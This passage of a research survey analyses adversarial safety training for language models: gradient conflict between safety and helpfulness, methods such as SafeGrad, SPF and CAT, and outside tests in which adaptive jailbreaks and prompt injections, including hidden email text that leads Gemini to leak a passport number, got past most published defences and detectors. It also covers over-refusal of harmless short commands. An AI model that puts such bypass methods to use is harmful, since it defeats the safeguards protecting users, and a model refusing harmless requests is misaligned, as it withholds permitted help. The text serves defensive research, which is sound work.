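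A second-order approximation shows how safety can fall without any initial conflict. If $s$ is the gradient of the safety loss $L_s$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, a step of size $\eta$ against the utility gradient $u$ changes the safety loss by about

$$-\eta\, s \cdot u \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, u^\top H u$$

The cosine affects only the first term. The second depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the safety loss is $50z^2$ for a single weight $z$, and the utility loss is $-3z$. The weight starts at 0, where the safety loss is lowest. The safety gradient is zero there, so the two gradients don't conflict. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $z$ to 0.3 and raises the safety loss from 0 to 4.5. The safety gradient is now 30 and the utility gradient is still −3, so they conflict on the next step, as a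 result of the first loss of safety rather than as its cause.

Guo and colleagues propose an explanation based on curvature. They estimated how sharply the probability of a refusal responds to the change in the weights that affects it most. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, this sensitivity had risen 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They conclude that the model still detects harmful requests but that its last layers no longer produce a refusal in response.

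Refusals return easily, which is good evidence for this conclusion. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut it from 59.6% to 2.1% on the model with the most safety training, without changing any weights. The experiment meant to locate the cause in the last layer is weaker evidence. Guo and colleagues copied the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But that output directly determines the next token, so copying it would transfer most of the safe model's behaviour no matter where the damage had occurred.

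The fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. With the reported batch size, five passes through 100 examples amount to 25 updates, and these lowered the original Llama model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. Training on 5,000 examples lowered it to 28.0%, close to guessing. An inner product only predicts the effect of small steps, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of updates this damaging. LoRA did much less damage. After LoRA training on the same 100 examples, the original Llama model had an attack success rate of 2.4% and an MMLU score of 68.2%, though the attack success rate reached 44.8% after 5,000 examples. Most adversarial training of language models uses LoRA, so the LoRA results are more relevant.

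These experiments also measure how utility training affects safety, whereas the question for adversarial training is how safety training affects utility. The first term of the approximation is the same in both cases, but the curvature term is different. If refusal depends on a few sensitive directions and general knowledge on many less sensitive ones, an update of the same size could destroy refusals and leave knowledge almost intact. This fits the small drops in MMLU after most adversarial training runs, but it does not explain over-refusal, which comes from the same sensitive part of the model's behaviour.

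### Gradient surgery in practice

SafeGrad applies gradient surgery to the customer's gradient whenever it conflicts with the safety gradient, then adds the safety gradient. It also replaces stock refusals with a loss that keeps the whole distribution of the model's replies to harmful requests close to that of the original model. With 20% harmful data, Yi and colleagues obtained these results on Gemma 3 4B:

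| Method | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
| SafeInstr (safety examples mixed in) | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| SafeGrad with stock refusals | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| SafeGrad with the original model's replies | 4.4% | 93.5% |

The method protects safety well and loses little accuracy, but the comparison does not show how much of this is due to the surgery. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples, so safety examples make up about a tenth of each batch. SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every update and gives it full weight. Adding that gradient without surgery might also have greatly reduced unsafe replies. A plot of the cosine rising to zero after surgery does not show how much the surgery contributed, since the formula always makes the cosine zero.

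Zhang and colleagues' method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), is a purer test because it never adds a safety gradient. It only removes parts of the utility gradient at steps where the two conflict. It removes about ten directions from each block of weights instead of one direction overall, and it computes them from a single refusal example. After fine-tuning on code, Llama's attack success rate was 0% with SPF and 28.5% without it, and its task accuracy was 98.0% with SPF and 98.3% without it. After training on harmful data alone, the attack success rate was 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without it.

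These results seem to contradict the finding by Guo and colleagues that low-conflict data still destroy safety. A likely reason is that SPF recomputes the safety gradient at every step, so it also detects conflict that develops during training, whereas Guo and colleagues chose their data once at the start. SPF also blocks more than the conflicting component, and the two groups used different data and learning rates.

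Some of SPF's results are better than expected from its design. Mistral 7B complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning on mathematics and 1.8% after fine-tuning with SPF. Removing the harmful parts of an update should only prevent safety from getting worse. Steps that agree with the safety gradient pass through unchanged and could improve safety, but such a large improvement from training on mathematics problems is surprising.

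Zhang and colleagues also prove that SPF barely slows learning on the task, assuming that the directions it removes are random and independent of the utility gradient. If each block of weights has $r$ rows and SPF removes $k$ directions, the bound on convergence worsens by a factor of $r/(r-k)$, or about 1.002 for $r = 4{,}096$ and $k = 10$. But the argument for using SPF depends on the removed directions being negatively correlated with the utility gradient. If much of the utility gradient lies in those directions, learning slows by more than the bound implies.

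When the two gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one at random and corrects only that one, so that neither objective is always favored. In the worked example, this would give an average progress of 5 on utility and 1.25 on the adversarial loss. The adversarial loss in the example still rises whenever the method corrects the adversarial gradient, so Gao and colleagues go too far in claiming that the two objectives always make progress in directions that do not oppose each other. They also trained versions with no correction and with both gradients corrected, and report that each had either more successful attacks or lower accuracy than the full method.

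The same paper compares NeuronGuard with CAT on four tasks. For all three models, CAT's accuracy on these tasks was 7, 7, 6 and 7 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning, while NeuronGuard's was usually much closer. There are two reasons to doubt this as direct evidence that adversarial training interferes with learning a task. Separate training runs would rarely produce the same four differences for every model, and the paper describes CAT as converting its perturbations back into tokens, which the method of Xhonneux's group does not do.

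### Cut-offs and unstable losses in CAT and CAPO

The objectives used in adversarial training can cause trouble without any conflict between safety and utility. Because CAT's away loss has no lower limit, Xhonneux and colleagues reduce the gradient once each safety term has reached a chosen level. Let $q$ be the quantity that training tries to raise, which is the log-probability of the refusal or the negative log-probability of the harmful answer. For a cut-off $c$, they replace $q$ with

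$$\begin{cases} q & \text{if } q \le c \\ 0.999\,c + 0.001\,q & \text{if } q > c \end{cases}$$

The two formulas agree at $q = c$, but beyond that point each further gain counts for only a thousandth as much. With $c = 5$ for the harmful answer, training almost stops pushing the answer's probability down once it is below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. The utility loss has no cut-off, so it then dominates the update. If the attacker finds a perturbation that raises the probability back above this threshold, the full gradient returns.

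The length of harmful answers may explain why R2D2's away loss, $-\log(1-p)$, did not give a usable model when Xhonneux and colleagues tried it in CAT. If each of 20 tokens in a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. When the loss is applied to the whole answer, its gradient is then about a millionth of that of $\log p$. The away loss would have almost no effect, even though the model might well give some other harmful answer. The toward loss, which makes refusals more likely, would have to provide nearly all the robustness. A failure of this kind is a fault of the loss function and is not evidence about whether safety and utility conflict.

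Training the DPO-based version of CAPO became unstable when Xhonneux and colleagues applied the attack to the original model as well as the model being trained. They suggest that the original model's probabilities are roughly the desired ones only when it sees the request without an attack.

The arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose the original model's log-odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer are 4 without an attack and −3 with one. If CAPO's target is an improvement of 2 over the unattacked model, the goal under attack is $4 + 2 = 6$, which is a firm refusal. If the target is the same improvement over the attacked model, the goal is $-3 + 2 = -1$, at which the model still prefers the harmful answer. This second goal also changes with the attack, and stronger attacks make it easier to meet.

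### How the optimiser changes the update

Training usually does not follow the gradient exactly. AdamW, the optimiser that both Yi's and Zhang's groups used, divides each coordinate of the gradient by its typical recent size. This can bring back a conflict that gradient surgery removed. The corrected utility gradient $(1, 2)$ is at right angles to the adversarial gradient $(-2, 1)$. If the typical sizes of the two coordinates are 1 and 4, the optimiser turns $(1, 2)$ into $(1, 0.5)$, and the inner product with $(-2, 1)$ is −1.5. The proofs for SPF cover plain gradient steps, so they do not apply here. To know the effect of an update, researchers should compare each gradient with the step the optimiser actually takes.

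Rescaling can also cancel the effect of a loss weight. If one loss term supplies nearly all of the gradient for a model parameter, multiplying that term by five also multiplies the parameter's typical gradient size by five, so the step stays about the same. The loss weight matters only for parameters where several terms have gradients of similar size. A developer who lowers the safety weight to protect helpfulness may therefore see less change than expected.

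### Cycling between attacker and defender

Training can also fail to settle when the attacker and the defender learn at the same time. The simplest example is the function $f(x, y) = xy$, where the defender chooses $x$ to make it small and the attacker chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$, where neither can gain by moving alone. With simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, the updates are

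$$x \leftarrow x - 0.1\,y, \qquad y \leftarrow y + 0.1\,x$$

Starting from $(1, 0)$, the players move to $(1, 0.1)$ and then to $(0.99, 0.2)$. They circle the solution about once every 63 steps. Each step multiplies their squared distance from the solution by 1.01, so after 100 steps they are $1.01^{50}$, or 1.64, times as far away as at the start. They move away even though both follow their gradients correctly, because each responds to the other's position just before the other leaves it.

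A standard remedy is the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and moves using the gradient from the trial position. In this example, the distance after 100 steps falls to 0.61 times its starting value. Adding a small penalty, equal to 0.1 times half of each player's squared distance from zero, has the same effect. Penalties that keep a language model close to its original version may also stabilise training, but they pull the model back towards that version, which is not necessarily robust and helpful.

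Letting the attacker finish its search before each defender step also prevents the spiral. If $y$ must lie between −1 and 1, the best attack is always 1 or −1, depending on the sign of $x$. The defender then moves steadily towards zero and stays within 0.1 of it. CAT is closer to this case, because it computes a ten-step attack from scratch for every batch. The risk of cycling is greater for R2D2, whose pool of attacks improves only gradually, and greatest for self-play.

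If a language model were cycling during training, old attacks would start to work again. Developers can check for this by saving attacks from every stage of training and testing each new version against all of them. In the injury experiment by Ziegler's group, later classifiers caught more of the old attacks, the opposite of what cycling would produce, but each had trained on all the attacks collected so far. A method that discards old attacks has less protection against forgetting them.

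### Three explanations for lost helpfulness

Conflict between the safety and helpfulness gradients is one explanation for a loss of helpfulness, but narrow training data or an over-optimised refusal could produce the same test scores. A negative cosine between the gradients therefore does not by itself identify the cause. Whenever safety training makes a model refuse a harmless request, either the gradient for answering that request must have opposed the update at some point, or the curvature of the loss must have caused the refusal. It is more useful to find out which harmless requests show the conflict than to show that conflict occurred.

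Researchers could therefore measure gradients on two sets of harmless requests, one from the utility data and one not used in training, such as short commands or the XSTest questions. Conflict on both sets would suggest that the objectives are hard to combine. If the conflict appears only on the unused set, the utility data are probably too narrow for the utility loss to correct the problem. R2D2's refusals of short commands fit this pattern. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same sensitivity to phrasing in their models, for both harmful and harmless requests. A developer could test this explanation by adding harmless commands to the utility data and changing nothing else. If the model then refuses fewer new harmless commands and stays equally robust, narrow data were the main cause.

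If refusal is over-optimised, attack success should level off first, while refusals of harmless requests keep rising as training pushes the safety terms further. This differs from robust overfitting, in which robustness on new inputs gets worse. Stopping over-optimised training earlier or applying a cut-off sooner should restore helpfulness with almost no loss of robustness. The MixAT experiments give some support for over-optimisation, because reducing the strength of the finished adapter preserved good robustness and lost little utility. However, weakening an adapter shrinks every change it makes, including those that come from conflict or narrow data, so the result does not rule out those causes.

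To test whether the adversarial and utility gradients conflict, researchers need to compare gradient surgery with simply lowering the safety weight. Both reduce the adversarial term's harm to utility, so surgery shows that gradient direction matters only if it produces a more helpful model at the same level of robustness. Researchers would also need to run the attack before computing each adversarial gradient, because a model that already refuses the plain request has little safety gradient on that request. They could then add up the changes in utility loss predicted from the adversarial part of each update. If the total is much smaller than the measured increase in utility loss, large steps, curvature or an unstable loss probably caused most of the increase.

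## Tests by outside attackers and reports on deployed models

Most of the success rates in the training experiments come from the people who built the defence or a competing one, and most of the attacks predate the defence. A real attacker can study the finished defence and design an attack for it. Tests by outsiders and developers' reports on their own commercial models give a better idea of how much protection remains against such attackers.

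### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used four kinds of attack: gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites promising attacks, and human attackers. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and for each defence they chose the attack most likely to work and adapted it. The original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

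Three of the 12 defences train the model on adversarial examples. MetaSecAlign teaches a model to ignore injected instructions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for tool-using agents, fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time and the evolutionary search 96%. Against StruQ, which has the same aim, a learned attacker made the model print the attacker's chosen phrase in every case tested. Against Circuit Breakers, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, a learned attacker succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests.

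Nasr and colleagues compare these failures to those of image classifiers trained on fixed or weak attacks. They argue that only training with attacks optimised inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack it optimises. This would favour methods such as R2D2, CAT and LAT, but the evidence they cite comes from image classifiers, and the 12 defences included none of these methods. The retest therefore provides little direct evidence about chat models trained on attacks updated during training.

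It did include one defence with a min-max objective, the prompt-injection detector Data Sentinel, which also failed. The detector prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the model fails to repeat the key. Its developers fine-tuned it against an adaptive attacker and reported that it missed almost no injections, even those from GCG. A learned attacker bypassed it in every case, and the main model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Optimising attacks during training is therefore not enough if the search misses a type of attack that someone else can find.

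Separate filters, which many products add to the model, did little better. The evolutionary search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors tested and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attacker could see each detector's confidence score, but a real attacker might not be able to.

The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition. On a selected subset of the tasks, they collectively beat the defences every time, while the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people because a success by any one of them counted. Even so, a developer who tests only with automated attacks will miss some weaknesses.

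Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an attacker can learn to fool an automatic judge without obtaining anything harmful. Their success rates are therefore fairly trustworthy, but we can't use them to rank the defences, which were tested on different tasks. The study also did not aim to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a defence that multiplied the attacker's work by ten would still count as broken.

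### Disagreement over what counts as progress

Rando and colleagues argue that such failures will continue because the security problems of language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both this paper and the retest of the 12 defences.

Researchers can estimate the worst case for image classifiers because a short program running PGD finds better attacks than any person could. But people still find many of the strongest attacks on language models, using tactics such as role-play and long conversations that are difficult to optimise automatically. Developers cannot train a model against the worst case if they have no way to search for it.

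A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the one that judges them can get a near-perfect score, because both models miss the same harmful answers. Companies update commercial models without announcing it, so a researcher who repeats a test may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they think worst-case security has barely improved. Suppose a model used to comply with 50 of 100 attack prompts and now complies with one. Its average failure rate has fallen by 98%, which helps protect users from casual misuse, but a patient attacker who finds the remaining prompt can still get the harmful answer.

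The paper also responds to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Another objection is that several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers protect users, but warn that complex and secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. When the aim is scientific understanding, they recommend studying problems with clear limits, such as jailbreaks confined to a prefix of fixed length.

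Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that developers should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, rather than to make them impossible. Cryptographers already judge a cipher by the work needed to break it. Jailbreak research seldom measures the work an attack requires. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

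Making attacks harder is worthwhile against people who would give up after a few attempts. It helps less when a successful attack can be reused, as when the same injected text works on thousands of users' emails. Attacks also have to become much harder. Nasr and colleagues say that a defence does not provide true security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

### How much computation an attack needs

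Ehghaghi and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with $P$ weights on $L$ tokens takes about $2PL$ of them. For 8 billion weights and 250 tokens, that is 4 trillion, or 4 TFLOPs. If request $i$ first yields a harmful answer on try $t_i$, then after at most $\lambda$ tries on each of $n$ requests, the attacker's success rate and average spending are

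$$R(\lambda) = \frac{\#\{i : t_i \le \lambda\}}{n}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{c}{n}\,\big(\min(t_1, \lambda) + \dots + \min(t_n, \lambda)\big)$$

where $\#$ counts requests and $c$ is the computation per try, taken here as constant. The main measure is $C(\lambda)$ at the first $\lambda$ for which the success rate reaches 50%. For example, suppose that each try costs 10 TFLOPs and that four requests succeed on the first try, the second try, the fifth try and never. The success rate reaches 50% after two tries. The attacker has by then made $1+2+2+2 = 7$ tries, or 1.75 per request, so the cost is 17.5 TFLOPs.

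The experiments used 200 HarmBench requests with at most ten tries each. They compared GCG, PAIR and an attack that picks at random from eight standard jailbreak templates. Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, has a published checkpoint from every stage of training, so one can track its robustness from stage to stage. The stages after the base model are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check (RLVR). The table also includes Qwen3-4B and SafeRL, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training.

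| Model | TFLOPs to reach 50%: GCG | PAIR | Templates | Success within ten tries: GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 base | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 SFT | Not reached | Not reached | 52.4 | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 RLVR | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 | 36% | 98% | 86% |
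| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made Tulu 3 much more robust, but the later stages undid part of the gain. Between the SFT and RLVR checkpoints, the attack templates' success rate rose from 50% to 90%, and the cost of reaching 50% success fell by half. Ehghaghi and colleagues think that DPO overfitted a fixed set of preferences containing few attacks, and that RLVR's all-or-nothing rewards did too little to reinforce refusals, but they tested neither explanation. The later checkpoints may also be better at following instructions, including harmful ones. The comparison did not measure helpfulness, so this cannot be ruled out.

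None of these stages is adversarial training, but later training for other purposes could weaken the robustness that adversarial training produces, just as ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals in the gradient experiments. A robustness test on an intermediate checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of the robustness of the model that users receive.

SafeRL is closer to adversarial training, because its developers used reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. Compared with the model it started from, SafeRL reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%, so safety training on one kind of attack can make another kind more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this result to the training data, which did not resemble GCG's strings of odd tokens. R2D2, which was trained on GCG, resisted GCG better than natural-language attacks.

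The benefit also varied by subject, which an average over all requests would not show. With the template attack, reaching 50% success on SafeRL took about five times as much computation for harassment, the category that required the most, as for cybercrime, which required the least. For cybercrime and illegal activities, the attack achieved more success per unit of computation against SafeRL than against the original model.

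Larger models seem more robust by this measure, but partly because they take more computation to run. Reaching 50% success with GCG took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model tested as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many weights, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much computation regardless of how well the model resists. GCG's success rate within ten tries fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, which is better evidence that the larger model is more robust.

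The absolute compute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. A single call to the judge would take about 30 TFLOPs by the paper's formula and average text lengths, more than the 9.2 TFLOPs reported for a successful template attack on the Tulu 3 base model. The attacks were also weak. GCG ran for ten steps instead of the usual hundreds, and nobody adapted an attack to a particular model.

These attacks took little time to run. GCG took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or roughly one to three minutes per request. PAIR and the templates took 9 to 18 seconds per request. If a defence made the attacks take ten times as long, GCG would still need at most about half an hour per request. Running time is a sensible measure of progress, but attacks on these models are still far too fast for it to deter a determined attacker.

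### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has published attack success rates from before and after it added adversarial training to a commercial model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested whether text hidden in an email or calendar entry could make Gemini send a user's private data to an attacker. The same text had to work across many conversations the attacker had never seen. Finding a highly successful text to use against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

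The developers used this procedure for Gemini 2.5:

1. Generate varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to private information.
2. Run several automated attacks, then have a language model use the successful ones as examples for writing thousands more.
3. Obtain a safe response to each attack by adding a warning to the prompt, and keep only responses that complete the user's task and ignore the injection.
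4. Fine-tune the model on the attacks and safe responses, and also train it with reinforcement learning.

The safe responses stay close to what the model would normally write, which should limit the damage to its other abilities. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

The table shows the success rate of the best text each attack found for stealing a passport number. TAP and Actor-Critic produce ordinary language, while Beam Search adds random tokens and resembles GCG. The team ran all three attacks anew against Gemini 2.5.

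| Task | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, but Beam Search accounts for much of the drop. For the two attacks in ordinary language, the average fell only from 91% to 62%. TAP still worked almost every time on the calendar task, whose tool was missing from the training data. Training made TAP's best text less effective, but there is no sign that it made TAP more expensive to run, since finding that text took 2,160 queries, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

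The model appeared much more robust against fixed attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools that were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

However, attacks optimised against the defended model are not always the strongest. When the team tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, attacks found on the undefended model worked better in 8 of 24 comparisons. This is probably because a defence can give the search for attacks misleading feedback without removing the weakness. A thorough test should therefore include both kinds of attack.

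The before-and-after figures do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, and they think Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset part of the benefit of adversarial training. If so, the table understates that benefit. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with a version trained without adversarial training would have settled the question.

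On the calendar task, the hardest one, a written warning did more than the training. When the developers told Gemini 2.0 not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8%. With the same warning, the rate for Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%. If the training and the warning worked independently, the rate would be about 10.2% (94.6% of 10.8%). The combination did somewhat better, perhaps because the model had learned from responses written with that warning in place. However, the warning could stop the model from sharing private data when the user wants it to.

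Shi and colleagues say that developers can train models adversarially without a noticeable loss of ability. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392, level with other top models, on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers. This rules out a severe loss, but it does not show how the same model would have scored without adversarial training. A general leaderboard can also miss narrow failures, such as the refusals of short harmless commands that Xhonneux's group found in R2D2.

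### Adversarial training alongside other safeguards

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort for a browser agent, which views web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. According to ITPro, OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and continuously trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, focusing on the attacks that currently succeed. This is closer to the min-max objective than training on one fixed collection of attacks. The value of this training depends on how many different techniques the attacker finds, since in the PIPETTE experiments a more successful attacker did not always produce better training data.

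OpenAI's attacker found a new class of prompt injection before the December 2025 update. TechInformed reports that the company responded in that update with both an adversarially trained model and tighter safeguards. Either change could explain any later drop in successful attacks. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The IH-Challenge experiment gives clearer evidence about OpenAI's training because it compares GPT-5-Mini before and after one training method, but it does not show how much that training contributes to a finished product. Newer products are not always more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that two automated attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5, 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against the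 newest model, Fable 5.1, although Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker model.

A test through a commercial interface measures the whole system, which may include filters on the prompt and the answer as well as the trained model. If 2% of attacks succeed, the model might resist 80% of attacks and a filter might stop 90% of the rest, or the model might resist only 20% and the filter might stop 97.5% of the rest. Adversarial training could have contributed far more to the first system than to the second. If an attacker found a way past the filter, attacks would succeed 20% of the time on the first system and 80% on the second.

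Usually only the developer can separate these effects. It can train two versions of a model from the same checkpoint, one with adversarial training and one without, and run new attacks on both with the filters off. The Gemini tests used new attacks with the external safeguards off, but they compared two generations of the model instead of two versions of the same one.
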